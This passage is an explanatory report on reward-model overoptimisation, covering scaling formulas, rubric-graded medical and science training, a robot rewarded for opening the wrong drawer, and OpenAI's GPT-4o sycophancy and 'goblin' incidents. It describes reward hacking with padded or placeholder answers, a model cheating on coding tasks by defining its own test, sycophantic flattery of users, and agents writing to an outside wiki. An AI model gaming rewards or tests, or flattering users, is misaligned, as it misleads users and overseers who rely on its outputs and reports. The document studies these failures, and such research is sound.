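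They then optimised a chatbot against each proxy, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning. They measured the distance from the starting chatbot as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting chatbot's reference reward set to 0, these formulas fitted the results:

best of n: reference reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: reference reward = d(α − β log d)

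α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d depends only on n. The table uses invented values of 0.8 for α and 0.16 for β.

| Answers to choose from | d | Reference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.94 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.93 |

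The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), or 2.5 in this example. Generating 1,400 answers instead of 100 gains only 0.06, and generating 60,000 is slightly worse than generating 100. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

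If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, they would slow the rise of the reference reward but never reverse it, as in the earlier calculation with 10,000 answers. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores are less reliable.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the reference reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times made no difference. A larger chatbot started out better and gained less from optimisation, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

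Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one in which the highest reference reward grows in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons:

highest reference reward = a + b√(log M)

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 6,000 adds 0.42b, while increasing it from 30,000 to 300,000 adds only 0.34b despite requiring 50 times as many new comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter reference and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. The trend held for the smaller proxies even when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. A formula using log M instead of √(log M) fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact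 formula. The researchers selected from or reweighted 8,192 ready-made answers per prompt rather than training a chatbot.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference.

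### A rubric as the proxy

Rubric rewards show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested it on the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger model cost 20 times as much, so they did not use it for training.

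The proxy and reference scores both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the chatbot's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content.

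As a remedy, the researchers omit a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and they always test with the full rubric.

Suppose one answer leads the others because it meets a single criterion worth 4 points, and another leads because it meets four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 0 or 4 points, while the second is between 1 and 3 points 88% of the time. A trick that satisfies one valuable criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

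| Subject | Criteria omitted | Highest reference score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Omitting criteria mostly slowed the decline. It hardly changed the peak score in medicine, so a developer who could reliably stop training at the peak would gain little from it there. Even with half the criteria omitted, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak. Each condition had only one training run, so the differences of one or two points in medicine could be chance. The gains in science are larger and also appeared in smaller chatbots.

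Omitting 60% of the medical criteria lowered the average to half a point below ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what a good answer needs. Repetition within a rubric also weakened the method, because if three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of omission, all three are omitted only one time in eight. Omitting similar criteria as a group improved the reference score further in both subjects.

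### Lenient graders and incomplete rubrics

A rubric score can rise without the answer improving to match, either because the grader credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes with a panel of three stronger models. To find grading errors, they had the panel regrade the training grader's set of answers with the same rubrics. To find omissions, they compared the panel's preferences with and without the rubric.

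One experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with either a weak or a strong grader. For each checkpoint, it measured the share of criteria the grader had just begun to credit that all three members of a panel rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel on the untrained chatbot's answers | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
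| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not its dose when the criterion asks for both. In other cases, the grader credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

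The strong grader also led to better results on HealthBench. The medical chatbot trained with the weak grader reached its peak score of 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

However, without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained chatbot to that second, trained chatbot on 78.4% of medical prompts. With the rubric, it preferred the trained one on 85.8%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to whether an answer included something, and only 8.6% to whether it was correct or avoided unwanted content.

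Better grading can't fix this. In an invented example, a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts that an answer should include and one point for avoiding a particular error. A grader that applied this rubric perfectly would give 7 out of 10 to a short answer with six of the facts and no errors, and 10 out of 10 to a long answer with all nine facts and three false claims that the rubric doesn't mention.

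In a comparison of all the runs, a stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The evidence about the rubrics' contents is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot on rubrics with more penalties.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that a weighted sum lets minor merits offset a serious error, such as the dangerous dose in the earlier bicarbonate example. Training a 4-billion-parameter chatbot on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained chatbot replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria for that case.

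The researchers detected the incentive before training by editing the chatbot's answers. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the same criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss. Their full method also rewrites the groups and adds conditions that cancel a group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained chatbot's score.

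### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the chatbot experiments, the reference score eventually fell or a panel noticed the damage. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the success rate, the usual reference, rises while training teaches a harmful habit. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using rewards from Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two models that judge camera images against an instruction. The simulator recorded which drawers had actually moved.

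| Reward used for training | Success | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Simulator's record of task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% |

A developer who checked only the success rate would have approved either learned reward, and the usual accuracy test would not have raised concern. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On the robot's attempts before training, Robometer scored 0.850 overall, but only 0.539 when the successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures.

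The overall figure is a weighted average. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17% of all failures, and in most of the rest the robot made little progress, which was easy to recognise:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer therefore owed its good average to easy cases, while training rewarded the cases that it could hardly distinguish from success.

The effect of training depends on how each outcome scores compared with the attempts it could replace. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for drift, the best policy satisfies

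new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score/β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose every attempt gets the average score for its type and β is 0.5. The formula then multiplies the probability of success by 3.6, that of a wrong-drawer failure by 3.4 and that of any other failure by 1.4. After rescaling so that they add up to 100%, success rises to 30% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%, close to the 27% and 25% in the experiment. Robometer gave successes the higher average score, and wrong-drawer failures grew anyway.

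Luo and colleagues tested this reasoning on a task in which the robot had to stack a particular cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted in advance that training with Robometer would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Training raised them from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The drawer problem also occurred on a real robot, where Robometer training raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials. The failure rate was 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

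The researchers' fix removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and scores them with Robometer. An attempt that opened only the wrong drawer then appears to have achieved nothing. This kept wrong-drawer failures at 16.0% in simulation and raised success to 31.3%. Training has to take place in a simulator, but the resulting policies also worked on the real robot.

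### Benchmark accuracy and trained behaviour

A reward model's accuracy predicted the trained policy's quality better in Wen and colleagues' study than in Razin and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues compared reward models that differed mainly in random label errors, so a less accurate model was probably worse everywhere.

Accuracy is less informative when errors concentrate in a few kinds of behaviour. In a simpler version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random input, Luo and colleagues compared two possible warning signs across their Robometer runs. The AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures correlated at 0.10 with the change in those failures, while the difference between the average score of wrong-drawer failures and that of all attempts correlated at 0.80.

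The rubric experiments also show that a modest difference in grader accuracy can have a large effect. In medicine, the weak grader agreed with the panel about 9 percentage points less often than the strong one, but across both subjects it gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training. Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria. Among the criteria it newly credited during training, the panel rejected at least 39%. These percentages have different denominators, but the low error rate on ordinary answers was a poor guide to what the chatbot would learn.

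A more useful test therefore starts with the policy developers intend to train. Luo and colleagues propose collecting its attempts, labelling the types of failure, and checking whether any harmful type scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. It needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. It misses any type of failure that nobody has thought to label or that the untrained policy never produces.

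### Limits on drift

A penalty for drifting from the starting policy slows overoptimisation, but in their experiments Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. The reference reward depended only on how far the chatbot had drifted, whether or not training included a penalty. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* similarly reports that a stronger penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only once the chatbot had stopped learning. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer failures increased with drift at every checkpoint, so gentler training would only have delayed them.

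A limit is still useful if developers know where to set it. For a simplified setting in which the intended rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, Aouad and colleagues proved that

gain in intended reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the intended reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4. Allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 then does not raise the limit on the chatbot's gain, but it leaves more room for overoptimisation. Developers don't know p for a real chatbot, so the practical lesson is that the permitted KL divergence should grow only slowly with the number of comparisons.

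Developers can also watch for a sign that learning has stalled. Mahmoud and colleagues had the chatbot write answers while given the rubric, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the chatbot learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In every run, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, while the weak graders' scores kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel, but it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

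### Several reward models

Combining several reward models helps where they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies of such ensembles. Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they reduce it but don't eliminate it. Using an ensemble also requires developers to train and run every extra model.

In the drawer experiment, the two reward models share a mistake that averaging their scores does not remove. RoboReward-8B's mean score was 0.95 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's gives means of 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.56 for all attempts. By the rule that Luo and colleagues tested, training on the averaged scores would still make those failures more common. Using the lower of the two scores for each attempt might help, but only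 if at least one model usually recognised the wrong drawer.

Rubric graders are also likely to share mistakes, since the weak and strong graders in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues had nearly the same proportions of each type of failure. Reward models built from the same language model can share its leanings too, as the one-word tests showed.

### Fresh labels

As the regret bound suggested, developers can improve coverage by labelling the policy's current answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If developers split the same total distance d into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each, the final reference reward increases by

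βd × log k

Going from two rounds to four therefore helps as much as going from one to two. This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. It must fail for very large k. In this calculation, more rounds also don't reduce any loss included in α, such as the loss from random errors.

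In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model throughout training without collecting new human labels. After each step, they treated the answer with the highest predicted reward as better than the one with the lowest. The reward model also received the chatbot's internal activity as input. With one training method, this approach raised an 8-billion-parameter chatbot's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 28.4% to 34.5%. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

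The method performed well, but these results are weak evidence about relabelling. If an answer scores highest because the reward model overrates it, labelling it the winner repeats the mistake. A version that updated only the final scoring layer, without using the chatbot's internal activity, reached a win rate of 31.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute its smaller gain to labels derived from the reward model's own scores. Testing relabelling would require judgements of the chatbot's new answers from people, or at least from an independent reference.

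### When the reference is also a model

Most of these experiments use one model to check another. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the reference model would shift its whole score curve up or down, but could not make the curve fall while the proxy's score rose. This is correct, but the bias may not be constant. If the reference model penalises long answers more than people do, and training makes answers longer, its score can fall even when people would see no decline.

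The choice of reference model can reverse the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared trained and untrained chatbots without seeing a rubric. On science questions, one preferred the untrained chatbot in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained chatbot, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. The medical decline is therefore much better supported than any claim about science. A reference model from the same family as the training grader also found a smaller medical decline than an unrelated one, so a reference model similar to the grader can understate the decline.

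Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using a panel of models from three developers and comparing them with human experts. The panel members' agreement with the experts scored about 79 to 81 out of 100, similar to the agreement among human graders. The comparison covered individual criteria, and the researchers don't rule out mistakes that the panel shares with the training graders.

Even a reference model that predicted human labels perfectly would miss errors in the labels. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study and give the example of a robot hand that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The drawer experiment largely avoids the problem because the simulator records which drawer moved, but no equivalent record exists for a medical answer.

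## Two cases from deployed chatbots

Reward signals have also misdirected the training of chatbots already in public use. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases in ChatGPT, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Both are less controlled than the experiments above, because OpenAI was investigating a product after something had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

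By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account of 2 May is more cautious, giving an "early assessment" that several changes, including the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, may each have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding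 sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the effects of separate changes can add up. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the difference by 0.3 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores 0.2 points higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 points higher after both.

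Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the new reward, since both relied on what users liked at the time.

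Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

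### Do people prefer agreeable answers?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined this question in three public sets of human comparisons. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the claim than the one that agreed less.

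| Data set | People choosing | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is justified because the user was right. However, visitors to Chatbot Arena, who are probably the most similar to ChatGPT users, strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. This supports OpenAI's statement that user feedback "can sometimes" favour agreeable answers, though indirectly, because none of the three data sets contains ChatGPT's thumbs ratings.

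Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on data that favours agreeing with valid claims may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

They also tested chatbots that had information about the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. This makes it plausible that memory contributed to the problem in April 2025, but the experiment didn't test that version of GPT-4o.

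People may prefer agreeable advice even when it affects them badly. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Advice that validated participants' behaviour made them less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict, but they still preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it.

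Many users were also attached to GPT-4o's manner. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that they objected when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and that the company then brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update by then, so these complaints don't show that users wanted that version.

### Finding the source of the goblins

The second case began with a mostly harmless verbal habit. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time, but mentions increased further with GPT-5.4.

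A second investigation found that the word was especially common in ChatGPT's responses to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed it to be a nerdy, playful and wise mentor. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. These figures imply that Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

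The playful prompt alone could have produced more goblins, so OpenAI looked at answers from reinforcement learning to test whether a reward was responsible. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give the answers with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

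Comparing answers to the same task matters because goblins are more relevant to some tasks than others. Fantasy stories may contain more goblins and score higher than answers to tax questions without the word affecting the score. Even within the same task, the answers with goblins may also have been funnier, and the humour may have raised their scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature words and scoring the answers again, but it doesn't report such a test. Early in training, this distinction makes little difference, because rewarding the funnier answers also makes goblins more common.

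The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of answers, and OpenAI does not report how many datasets there were or how much the scores differed. The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with the reward favouring creature words in 16 of them. If the reward were equally likely to favour or disfavour creature words in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, it would favour them in 16 or more of 21 about 1.3% of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the effect could still have been small in each dataset.

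### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It tracked creature words during training with and without that prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In a hypothetical example, mentions might triple from 2% to 6% of answers with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it. The habit could therefore spread to answers without the prompt and still be far more common with it.

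OpenAI also describes a feedback loop from reusing the model's answers as training data. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers mention goblins, so training makes such answers more common. Developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. This makes the model still more likely to mention goblins.

A small advantage can grow quickly in this way. As an invented example, suppose 1 in 1,000 answers mentions a goblin and those answers receive a reward 0.1 points higher than the others. By the formula used for the drawer experiment, with β at 0.05, training raises their share to about 0.7%. If the next model starts there and trains on the same reward, the share reaches about 5%. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons,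 trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people noticed this instruction before the company explained it.

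In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how such a habit spreads in small open models. They fine-tuned the models with different system prompts on answers that all mentioned goblins, then counted mentions of goblins in new answers.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a specific system prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
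| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Without one, then with a specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When models learned to mention goblins only under a specific prompt, the habit hardly spread to other prompts. But when they had already had goblin training without a system prompt, the same training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers used the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the only training prompt, and mentions were then about 62 percentage points more common under it than under the others.

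These results suggest that reused data may have mattered more than direct spread from the Nerdy prompt. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples, whereas OpenAI rewarded it through reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning on coding tasks that a model could pass by defining its own test. A model trained with a programmer prompt cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, including one that told it not to cheat. Reinforcement learning can therefore spread a habit to other prompts without reused data. A penalty for changing how the model answers when it has no system prompt reduced cheating to at most 0.2% while keeping most of the gain in accuracy.

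### A real preference and an accidental correlate

OpenAI says the thumbs signal came from users. It doesn't say how it built the Nerdy reward, which could have come from human comparisons, a language model with written instructions, or something else. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any. The goblin case is therefore evidence about a reward signal, and may not involve a model of human feedback. OpenAI hasn't published either reward, so nobody outside the company can inspect them with the methods described earlier.

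The two signals seem to have failed for different reasons. Users can really prefer agreement that conflicts with the Model Spec, so predicting their thumbs ratings more accurately would not have removed the conflict. OpenAI had to change how much user approval counted, or add another signal that counteracted sycophancy. In the goblin case, the company wanted a playful style, and creature words happened to accompany it. A reward that measured playfulness more accurately probably would not have favoured those words.

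Goblin mentions are also easier to find than sycophancy. A word search is a good start, although someone still has to check whether a creature it finds, such as a frog, is relevant to the answer. Removing every answer that agrees with the user would also remove many correct ones. Wu, Li and colleagues explain that detecting sycophancy means comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

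User reactions can still help without serving as a reward. In January 2026, OpenAI described using language models to find past conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and to check whether ChatGPT had caused this by misbehaving. The company says it doesn't optimise for users' mood in this work. This search should help find behaviour that upsets people, but it could easily miss flattery they enjoy.

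### Frequency and cause in company accounts

Both accounts show that the behaviour occurred in a deployed product despite OpenAI's tests, but they give much less information about how common it was. OpenAI doesn't report what share of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic before or after the update. A 175% rise in "goblin" could mean going from 1 to 2.75 answers per 100,000, or from 1 to 2.75 per 100. Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, notes that the goblin account lacks absolute rates and confidence intervals, and doesn't separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the reused data.

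User complaints can't fill this gap, because they don't show how many conversations went well. People are also more likely to complain about behaviour they recognise as strange. A reward that made answers slightly less accurate might affect far more conversations without attracting attention.

The GPT-4o account is weaker on cause. Rolling back the update removed all three changes at once, so the recovery can't show which one mattered, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model with different combinations of them. Some outside accounts are more definite but add no evidence. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on AI behaviour, relies on OpenAI's public statements but names a miscalibrated feedback loop as the cause. A forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, attributes the sycophancy to training on thumbs ratings and leaves out the other changes.

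The goblin account has better causal evidence because OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks and followed the habit through training. But OpenAI doesn't report the most direct test, which is to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, changing nothing else. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the company withdrew the Nerdy personality, but this removed the Nerdy prompt without undoing the earlier training, so we can't tell from the fall how much the reward had contributed.

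Companies also choose which incidents to report, so a count of published incidents can't serve as an estimate of how often failures occur. In one example, which was not a reward-model case, OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The admission came a day after outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

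Later that month, OpenAI released a framework for reporting such behaviour, along with six new incidents. Pearl (2026) reports in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* that the company intends to publish sooner, even if it hasn't fully explained or fixed the problem. Earlier publication would give outsiders more cases to study, but the first explanation of each may be less reliable. Outsiders also couldn't tell how often such behaviour occurs unless OpenAI reported how many conversations or training runs it had checked in total.
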